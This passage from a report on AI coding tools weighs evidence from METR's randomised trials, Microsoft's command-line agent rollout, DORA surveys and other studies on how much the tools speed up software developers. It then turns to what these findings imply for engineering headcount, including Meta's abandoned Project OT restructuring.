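A more serious objection is that developers may have done more work when they had AI. On the tasks where they had it, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. If the extra lines were useful tests or features, the longer times would partly reflect a better product. But in that case, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have slowed down more than the others, and they slowed down less. This comparison relies on the developers' memories, so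 it weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

The 16 developers in METR's study knew a large project well, so their results are a poor guide to how AI affects a new employee, a start-up with three months of code, or an engineer learning a language. METR also estimated that AI had sped up some of the 16. The tasks did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs, which are a large part of maintainers' work.

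A participant who works on the website LessWrong wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had become much more capable since he began in February. He had also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small coding style mistakes, which he thought stored instructions could largely have prevented.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time feel shorter.

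*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which most participants preferred GitHub Copilot even though it didn't make them faster or more successful. It also cites a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time checking Copilot's suggestions.

An error of this size can reverse a headcount forecast. A manager who believed the developers' own estimate would conclude that the same work needed 20% fewer hours, when METR measured 19% more. The gap of 39 percentage points may not apply to other self-reports, since this was one small group using one generation of tools. Still, surveys in which developers say they feel faster are weak evidence that they work faster.

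### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

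| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that developers were faster. METR (2026) called the result for returning developers a "speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily mistake for a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, criticises claims that the new study had shown an 18% productivity boost. Those claims have the direction right but overstate the certainty, since the interval includes zero, the figure applies to ten people, and METR itself called the data unreliable. Also, an 18% cut in time would be a 22% rise in output per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

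The change between the two trials is somewhat clearer than either late-2025 figure. The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that drop would run from roughly 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough because the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not, and they may have submitted different kinds of task.

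The result for new developers is harder to explain. If the size and maturity of projects limited AI's usefulness in early 2025, new developers, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more than returning developers, but the estimate suggests they gained less. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from how developers chose which tasks to submit.

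### Why the comparison without AI broke down

METR's coin flip could do nothing about people and tasks that never entered the experiment. By late 2025 both had started to go missing.

More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The developers who felt most strongly presumably expected the most from AI, so METR was left with a more sceptical group.

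Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he could finish in two hours with AI but that would take him twenty without it.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts half of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so the average time with AI is 40 minutes, a saving of 33%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the average with AI for the remaining 75 is about 47 minutes. The trial would then find a saving of 22%, even if METR randomised those 75 tasks correctly.

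METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The lower rate probably drove away more of the keenest AI users, since a developer who finds it tedious to work without AI might do so for $150 but not for $50. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

Some developers then failed to finish tasks that METR had randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If developers tended to abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, and AI would again look less useful than it was.

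Running agents in parallel also made it unclear what "time spent on a task" meant. Suppose two tasks take 30 minutes each by hand, and an agent needs 40 minutes for each. If the developer starts two agents at once, both tasks are finished after 40 minutes. Each task has taken 33% longer than it would by hand, but the two together have taken 33% less time. Developers who switched to something unrelated while an agent was running told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

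Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the time saved. A few could have the opposite effect. For example, some developers switched to tasks that suited AI when they had agents, and saving ten hours on a task is worth less if nobody would have done it by hand.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The blog post that criticised the 18% claims slightly overstates the selection problem when it says that developers "won't work without" AI, since METR thought that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. However, this minority probably includes the people who gain most from AI.

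### Experiments that could replace it

METR proposed six ways forward, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules, but would cost more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise, because developers differ greatly and METR could no longer compare each person's work with and without AI.

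METR also plans to use questionnaires, such as its survey of technical workers, and tests of what agents can do alone, such as its time horizons. Researchers can also study records of ordinary work. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR examined whether 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organisation's technical staff could put an upper bound on productivity gains. With such records, volunteers don't have to give up AI, but researchers can't tell how long the work would have taken without it, or whether the person would have done it at all.

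The remaining proposal is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports such a pilot from November. The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

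Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the pilot compared two models, so it does not measure how much time either saves compared with working by hand. The result also comes from a single task in AI research, where newer models may have improved unusually fast.

An employer can still create a group without AI if it controls the tools. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day trial at a large Indian IT services firm in August 2026. They randomised 6,806 employees into three groups: 849 to work without AI, 2,977 with a weaker set of models and 2,980 with a stronger one. They expected about 5,000 to attend. The firm withdrew everyone's existing AI tools without announcing it, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could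 stay away because they had been assigned to work without AI.

The design may have the opposite bias to METR's. Employees who suddenly lose their usual tools may try less hard, which would make AI look better. But the researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the written assignment, and AI would save a lot of time on those tasks.

Participants received half of the tasks as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the interview tasks. This comparison bears directly on Brooks's argument that deciding what to build is the hard part, which METR's trials did not test.

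Researchers can also recruit people who have not yet started using the tools. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) randomly assigned social scientists to receive two months of Claude Code or to a control group. Over six months, the 400 who received it started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

However, some of the control group also used AI. By one measure, 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. When the groups differ so little in what they use, a trial will tend to find a small effect even if the tool has a large one. The participants were also social scientists, not software developers, but the same problem would affect any trial in an occupation where AI is already common.

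### The earlier trials

Peng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that companies quoted most often. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). GitHub, which sells Copilot, carried out the research and used it in marketing.

The task also suited the tool. METR's researchers point out that the task was very basic, that participants could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The result is good evidence that autocomplete can speed up writing a small, standard piece of code, but poor evidence about the rest of an engineer's work.

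*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* is more useful for forecasts about companies, because it measured ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an autocomplete tool. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

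That is the gain for developers who used the tool. MIT Sloan reports that average adoption at the three companies was only about 60% after a year. If the others gained nothing, giving everyone access would have raised output by roughly 16%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, so the effect on a team would also depend on how experienced its members were.

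Borg and colleagues describe a Google trial in which 96 of the company's developers did the same realistic programming task. Those with AI were 21% faster on average, but the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for skill and familiarity with the task. Senior developers seemed to gain more than junior ones.

### Whether other developers can maintain the code

A tool that saves an hour today could add two hours of work next year if it leaves behind code that nobody else understands. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without AI.

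The new participants took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as other code, and the quality of their work was similar. Any difference was small and very uncertain. This counts against the fear that the time saved with an AI assistant is offset by extra work for colleagues.

The experiment provides little evidence about how agents affect a codebase over several years. Participants worked on one modest application, before agents were widely used. Borg and colleagues warn that AI may still cause harm by producing too much code, or by letting developers stop thinking through what they build. Neither problem is likely to show up after a single feature.

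In the first phase, AI users took 30.7% less time at the median, and the researchers estimated a speed-up of 55.9% for habitual users. The researchers treat these figures as observational. The figures are weaker evidence than the result on maintenance because people who habitually use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how fast they work.

### Why the results differ so much

| Trial | Work | Participants | AI tools | Result |
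|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One small web server | 95 freelancers | Autocomplete | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 4,867 developers | Autocomplete | 26% more tasks completed |
| Google | One realistic task | 96 Google developers | Autocomplete, chat and assisted pasting | 21% faster |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | One feature in a web application | Mostly professionals | Assistants of late 2024 | 30.7% less time (observational) |
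| METR, early 2025 | Own tasks in large, mature projects | 16 experienced maintainers | Chat and early agents | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025 | Own tasks in open-source projects | 10 returning and 47 new developers | Coding agents | 18% and 4% less time, both uncertain |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Cui and colleagues' result and that of METR's 2025 trial. If developers complete 26% more tasks of the same size in the same hours, each task takes 21% less time. The corresponding interval, from 6% to 32% less time, does not overlap with METR's interval of 2% to 39% more time.

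The choice of outcome could explain a good part of that gap. The number of pull requests can rise without any extra work being done, whereas METR fixed its tasks in advance. Measured by lines of code, the developers in METR's 2025 trial would have looked much more productive with AI, although they took longer to finish. Outcome measures vary across the whole field. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using only five.

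The kind of task and the developer's knowledge of the code probably matter more. The largest gain was among participants writing a small program from scratch, and the only slowdown was among people working on code they had known for years. Researchers studying "experience" can easily confuse that knowledge with general skill. A senior engineer in an unfamiliar codebase may gain a lot, because she can judge the AI's suggestions but doesn't yet know where everything is. This might explain why the Google and METR results differ, though neither trial was designed to test it.

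METR's first result was worse than the earlier ones even though its developers had stronger models than Peng's freelancers, so better tools can't explain that difference. They are the most plausible reason for the improvement between METR's two trials, since many of the other conditions stayed similar. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor estimate for late 2026, even for experienced maintainers of large projects. For the returning developers, METR's interval ranges from 38% less time to 9% more with the tools of late 2025, and the people and tasks missing from the trial make the less favourable half of that range less likely.

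## What developers report, merge and release at work

Researchers running a trial fix the tasks in advance, whereas developers at work choose what to do next. AI changes what they choose by making some jobs quick enough to do for the first time. Those extra jobs may not be worth much, so researchers studying ordinary work have to separate how much faster developers work from how much more they achieve.

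### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. They included 129 academics or PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 managers or founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for value, as judged by the respondents, their teams or their leaders, were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

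METR came close to asking about headcount in one version of its question, which asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. An answer of 2 would mean one person with AI does the work of two without it. METR also asked how many months it would have taken to produce last month's value without AI, and what fraction of the value would have remained. Answers to these last two questions should have roughly matched but differed noticeably, so respondents probably found the questions hard.

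METR illustrates the gap between speed and value with an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose it takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed-up for the whole week is then:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

The academic seems to work almost four times as fast, though nine-tenths of the week has not changed. Suppose the website, which took four hours, is worth as much as eight hours of the academic's usual work (an invented figure). The value of the week then rises by only 10%. An employer who wanted the same value as before could cut 9% of such staff, whereas a cut based on the speed figure would be 74%.

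The survey's medians also lead to different forecasts. At fixed output, a threefold gain would let a company cut two-thirds of its engineers, while a gain of 1.4 to 2 times would let it cut 29% to 50%. Even the lower range is probably too high. METR's staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured speed in its 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

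The sample is also unusual, so the medians may not apply to engineers at a typical company. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The respondents were willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI, and many were paid for it. Half regularly used Claude Code, and only a quarter were software engineers.

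Self-reports can also change in ways that are hard to explain by changes in the tools. Between Atlassian's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Coding agents improved a great deal in that year, so real savings are unlikely to have fallen so far. Developers may have got used to AI's speed and stopped counting it as time saved, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. A forecast based on the first survey would differ greatly from one based on the second.

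### What developers say and what their editors record

Few studies compare developers' self-reports with their behaviour. METR knows of only one, its own 2025 trial, that collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

The next best evidence comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, ending in October 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. Half of the developers had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 other developers who used AI tools. The table compares the survey answers with the trends in the logs.

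| Aspect | Survey answers after adopting AI | Measure in the logs | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% higher | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Editing one's own code | 44% more, 7% less | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Code quality | 48% better, 10% worse | Debugging sessions started | No trend | −0.46 |
| Use of outside code | 37% more, 19% less | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
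| Switching between tasks | 26% more, 21% less | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that developers noticed little change apart from higher productivity. That somewhat understates the survey results, since respondents who said they edited their code more far outnumbered those who said they edited it less. The clearest mismatch between what developers did and what they noticed is in task switching. AI users returned to the editor from other windows more and more often, but about half of the survey respondents noticed no change, and the rest were almost evenly split between noticing an increase and a decrease.

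Characters typed is an odd measure of productivity for a tool meant to save typing. How the researchers chose the two groups could also explain part of the difference. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, while non-users only had to be active in the first and last months of the study. The researchers counted a month without activity as zero, so breaks near the end could pull down the non-users' trend but not the AI users'. The non-users may also have used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, which the logs did not track.

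The logs show that AI users typed and deleted more. This is better evidence that their work changed than that they got more done, because a developer who spends an afternoon writing and discarding code can produce the same pattern as one who finishes two features.

### Why the studies do not add up

Researchers can't average all these results because they have measured different things. In their systematic review, Wittig and Mailach found 187 measures in 45 papers. Even "time to complete a task" could mean minutes on a clock, a percentage that developers estimated afterwards, or agreement with a statement that AI saves time. Readers can compare the direction of such results but not their size.

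Wittig and Mailach therefore counted how many results were positive and how many were not. Positive results were more common with weaker methods. In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Results described only as a tendency were positive 82% of the time, compared with 54% for results tested statistically.

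Questionnaire wording probably contributes to this. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, so responses to this statement alone cannot show whether the tool did harm.

Counting results by direction also has limits, because it gives a 5% gain the same weight as a 50% gain and counts a paper with ten results ten times. The review is good evidence that the choice of method affects the results, but it can't show how much a particular survey overstates the effect of AI.

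The papers also rarely give enough context to explain why they disagree. Wittig and Mailach found 44 factors, such as experience or task difficulty, that authors had discussed as possible influences on their results. METR's paper on its 2025 trial covered 21 of them, while the median paper covered one. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who use these tools. Most of the surveys covered immediate productivity, but few covered maintenance or results for the organisation, which matter more to anyone deciding how many engineers to employ.

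### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Both run in the command line, a window where developers type instructions to the computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses company records covering tens of thousands of engineers to estimate how the agents affected the number of pull requests engineers merged.

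The researchers selected engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a recent four-week period. For comparison, they sampled engineers who created pull requests but never used either tool, and randomly divided them into ten groups. They then fitted a statistical model to how the adopters' daily merges had varied with those of the ten groups over the previous 461 days.

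From 5 January to 29 April, the model used what the non-adopters actually did to predict what the adopters would have done without the agents. This prediction is the counterfactual, and the estimated effect is:

lift = (observed merges − predicted merges) ÷ predicted merges

The researchers found that adopters merged 24% more pull requests per engineer per day than the model predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. For example, if the model predicted 0.50 per day, a 24% lift would mean adopters merged 0.62.

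The comparison controls for anything that affects both groups alike, such as holidays or a company-wide deadline. Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot's autocomplete, chat and editor-based agent for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to those tools. The gain over using no AI could be larger.

### How far to trust the 24%

Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked the model by pretending that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. The model should then have found no effect, and it estimated a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. It evidently predicts the adopters' merges fairly well when nothing new happens.

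That check cannot rule out that engineers adopted the agents in January because they were starting new projects. An engineer who starts a big project in the new year has a good reason to try a new tool and will probably merge more code anyway. If many adopters did this, the model's estimate of the agents' effect would include some of that extra code.

The agents may also have affected the comparison group. If adopters produced more code and their colleagues had to review it, those colleagues would have had less time for their own pull requests. The model would have predicted too few pull requests for the adopters and overstated the lift. But some non-adopters probably gained from the agent in their editors, and if those gains grew after January, the model would have understated the lift.

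The gain lasted for the four months of the study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the decline may be due to chance. Because the gain lasted, novelty alone is a less likely explanation, though four months is too short to show whether the extra code becomes a burden later.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents, so stable differences between engineers could not affect the result. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days of use. Time off may explain part of the larger figure, because an engineer who takes two days off can hardly use an agent on five days that week and will usually merge less. Engineers may also use agents most in weeks when their work is well suited to agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues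 therefore treat this result as an association and do not claim that five days of use causes a 50% gain.

### Who gained most

Mid-level engineers merged an estimated 21.3% more pull requests in weeks when they used AI on three days. Engineers below that level and managers above it gained more. Gains were also larger among the newest and longest-serving employees than among those in the middle.

Part of this may be because a small increase is a large percentage of a small number. A manager who goes from two merged pull requests a month to three has gained 50%, but the team gets only one more change a month. New employees also merge more as they learn their jobs. The researchers left out people who had been at Microsoft for less than six months when they first used an agent, but the rest of the first-year group may still have been learning.

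Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without it. For Claude Code, the difference was 11.4%. This comparison is too weak to show which tool is better, because nobody assigned the tools at random. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used them for different work or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's systems better. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

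### What a merged pull request leaves out

A count of merged pull requests doesn't measure the size of each change, and it rises when engineers fix mistakes they merged earlier. If an engineer merges an agent's buggy code on Monday and a repair on Tuesday, the count rises by two, although correct code would have needed only one pull request.

Engineers might also split their work into smaller pieces. *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, describes an analysis that tested for this. The strongest gains were in pull requests that changed seven or more files, which is evidence against splitting as the main cause. But agents can write more code than a task needs, so a larger pull request may not contain more useful work.

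Data from another vendor make splitting look more important. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that AI use was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests. If both figures describe the same teams, developers merged about 64% more pull requests per task (1.98 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.64). They may have divided their tasks more finely, made more corrections, or done work not recorded as tasks. In any case, a pull request in 2025 was no longer the same unit of work as before. Faros AI also found that the organisations' delivery measures stayed flat.

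The 24% gain in merged pull requests at Microsoft is therefore closer to an upper figure than a central one for a headcount forecast, at least for that generation of agents. It applies to active engineers who adopted early, and engineers who have to be told to use an agent may gain less. If half of a company's engineers gained 24% and the rest gained nothing, the company would merge 12% more pull requests. It could then cut at most 11% of its engineers without reducing output, and only if the extra pull requests were as valuable as the old ones.

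### Field studies that found no change

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also list workplace studies in which AI made no measurable difference. One followed 39 developers at a single company for two years and found no change in the number of commits. Another found no change in commit volume in three teams. Some randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests. Butler, one of the three Microsoft researchers, had co-written the paper on one of those experiments.

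Small studies can miss a gain as large as Microsoft's. Suppose the change in commits varies among developers with a standard deviation of 80 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure, since commits depend on the project). With 39 developers, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points (1.96 × 80 ÷ √39). A study of that size could easily fail to distinguish a true gain of 24% from no change.

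The studies also tested different tools, with most of the earlier ones testing autocomplete or chat. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead if a company changes its projects or loses staff in the meantime.

A study by He and colleagues of Cursor, an AI code editor, is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's result. Open-source projects produced more commits and lines of code after developers adopted Cursor, but the gain faded in the second month and was gone by the third. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who cite the study in their Microsoft paper, suggest that agents have improved since then, and that a project's average gain falls when less enthusiastic developers start using the tool. If the second explanation is right, Microsoft's results from early adopters would also overstate the gain from everyone using agents.

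Together, the null results are fairly weak evidence that agents have no effect, but much better evidence that a company can't assume a large gain from buying them.

### Review and testing

After an engineer writes a change, a colleague usually reviews it and automatic tests check that it works with the rest of the software. The company can release it to users only after these checks. If the change fails, someone has to find out why and either repair it or go back to the old version. Any of these stages can hold up the rest. By Amdahl's law, the time spent on the other stages limits how much a company gains from writing code faster.

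Agents increase the load on reviewers because developers submit more changes and each change is larger. The GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests after adopting all three generations of AI tools. The average pull request therefore contained roughly seven times as many lines. Some of those lines were probably in files that nobody needs to read closely, but reviewers still have to work out which files those are.

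Even a modest increase can cause long delays if reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, the average wait is:

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

Here *u* is the share of reviewing time in use. If reviews take 30 minutes and fill 75% of the time set aside for them, a change waits an hour and a half on average. If developers then submit 24% more changes of the same size, reviews fill 93% of the time and the average wait rises to more than six and a half hours.

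In practice, teams keep review queues from growing forever by giving more people reviewing duties, using AI for a first check, or reading less carefully. Extra reviewing takes engineers' time and less careful reading may let more faults through, so a company that does either loses part of what it gained from faster coding.

The most recent industry data are consistent with this. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report by JetBrains in which teams mention pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells software for running such tests.

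According to Confident Commit, large AI-written changes were breaking builds at the start of 2026, and the success rate on the main version of the code fell to its lowest in five years. By August the rate had recovered and teams were repairing broken builds sooner, but most were not delivering software any faster. Test runs on unfinished work had risen by 40% since the first quarter, because developers had started more work at once than they could review and combine.

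This suggests that at least some of the bottlenecks are temporary. Testing seems to have adapted within months, while review, which depends more on people's attention, has been slower to change. If AI does more of the reviewing and companies trust its reviews, the gap between code written and software released could narrow quickly.

### Rework

Some AI-written code never reaches users. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study by Sahoo and colleagues, which found that developers later deleted 18% of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote almost 7%. A company that reported its acceptance rate as a sign of productivity would have counted the deleted and rewritten code too.

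Evidence about faults that appear later is mixed. Wittig and Mailach counted 16 results on code quality, of which only three were negative. Two papers, one of them by Faros AI, reported more bugs and issues, and a third found that developers revised their pull requests more often after their company introduced an AI tool. These studies mostly cover tools from before 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much rework current agents cause.

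A rise in failures can cancel out a gain in speed without showing up in the number of pull requests. Suppose a team merges *N* changes a month, a share *q* of them fail, and each failure takes *k* further changes to repair. The number of changes left for new work is:

new work = *N*(1 − *kq*)

If a team merges 100 changes, 10% fail and each failure takes two more changes to repair, 80 of the 100 are left for new work. If agents raise the total to 124 but the failure rate rises to 15%, about 87 are left, a gain of only 8.5%. At a failure rate of about 18%, the gain disappears, although the team still merges 24% more pull requests. Apart from the 24%, these figures are invented, and better agents could just as well reduce failures, which would make the gain in new work larger than 24%.

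### What DORA found about throughput and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, tries to measure both throughput and instability. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) defines throughput as the volume and speed of changes moving through a company's systems, and instability as a measure of how reliably its releases succeed. DORA's measures include the time a change takes to reach users and the share of changes that fail. A team performs well only if its throughput is high and its instability is low.

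*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers. Teams that used more AI reported higher throughput but also more instability. The throughput result differed from the previous year's, though DORA had also changed how it measured the outcomes. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the throughput result was "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement".

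The survey shows correlations, and the same people reported both their use of AI and their team's results. A well-run team may adopt AI sooner and also release software faster for other reasons. DORA also expressed the effects in standard deviations, which compare teams with one another and don't convert directly into a percentage gain in output per developer, let alone a number of jobs.

The rise in instability is somewhat more convincing because developers who like AI tools would tend to understate how often releases fail. It also fits the explanation that code arrives faster than teams can check it.

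Google's 2026 report builds on the 2025 research and adds a method for estimating the financial return from AI. It predicts that productivity at most organisations will follow a "J-curve", dipping at first while staff learn the tools, check the output and adapt their tests, and then growing. This is plausible, but the report also says that nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. The prediction can't be tested without a deadline, because a company whose productivity has fallen for three years could still be in the dip.

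The report describes its financial figures as "a high-uncertainty estimate meant to spark a conversation" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Google, which sells AI coding tools, argues that less rework would free engineers' time, equivalent to "free headcount", which companies could use to build new features. It does not present the return mainly as a saving on staff.

### When companies count AI use

Any of these measures can become unreliable if people know they are judged by it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, is especially easy to inflate because an agent can use millions without producing anything useful.

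In early 2026, a Meta employee created a dashboard that let colleagues compete to be the company's top user of AI tokens. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a Fortune report quoted by Murphy-Hill and colleagues. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

Nobody has shown that this person's work was useless. But agents often reread the same files at every step, so an engineer running a few badly set up agents day and night could use more tokens, and therefore rank higher, than one who gives a single agent a precise instruction and gets a correct result on the first attempt. Once employees compete on the ranking, total token use can rise because they find AI more useful, because they want to win, or because their agents have become less efficient.

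Pressure to use AI can be milder than a leaderboard. Microsoft engineers had 82% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI if their direct manager used it, but only 22% higher odds of continuing to use it. Managers and their staff may do similar work that suits the tool. The gap between trying and continuing would also fit with some people trying it to please their manager and then stopping. A count of everyone who has tried the tool would still include those people.

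Targets for the amount of code would do more damage, because agents make code so easy to produce. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the 17-fold rise in lines of code came with only a 30% rise in releases. A manager who rewarded lines of code would see an enormous apparent gain in productivity and might conclude that the company needed far fewer engineers. Engineers could increase it further by asking their agents for longer programs, which their colleagues would have to review and maintain.

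## Companies and projects that tried smaller engineering teams

By early 2026, coding agents were producing so much code that some companies began to reorganise around smaller teams. Meta planned some of the deepest cuts but abandoned most of them before learning whether they would work. Most of the successes were single projects in which a very experienced engineer directed the agents and had a reliable way to check the result.

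### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives at Meta drew up a plan called Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation". Reuters revealed it in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), using internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Under the plan, AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by smaller groups of people. Executives explored scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60%.

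Meta planned two rounds of changes, in May and November. It would lay off some people, offer others jobs in new units, close vacancies and push out those it considered poor performers. One human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as those three years earlier, when Meta lost about 25% of its staff.

According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, an internal Meta document called the AI-Native Playbook set out the new structure. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people, though this change would not by itself reduce headcount. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and the head of each unit would oversee 30 to 50 people.

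Meta had tried five pods the year before, each with two or three engineers and a designer. TechSpot reports they were meant to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month planning cycles. A pilot like this can show how quickly a small group tries out ideas, but it is weak evidence of whether the same group could run a product people already depend on.

On the night of 19 May, hours before Meta's first round of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for another round in November. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and that week it moved 7,000 others into AI roles. Reuters could not establish why he called off the November planning. By then employees were in revolt, internal data on AI agents were disappointing, and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not "accelerated" as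 he had expected, though he still expected benefits within three to six months.

Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* gives the fullest version of Meta's account. The company confirmed that Project OT existed and called it a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data for AI models. It said that it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce, that the figure applied only to some teams, that the exercise excluded several major units, and that every scenario included the option of moving people instead of laying them off.

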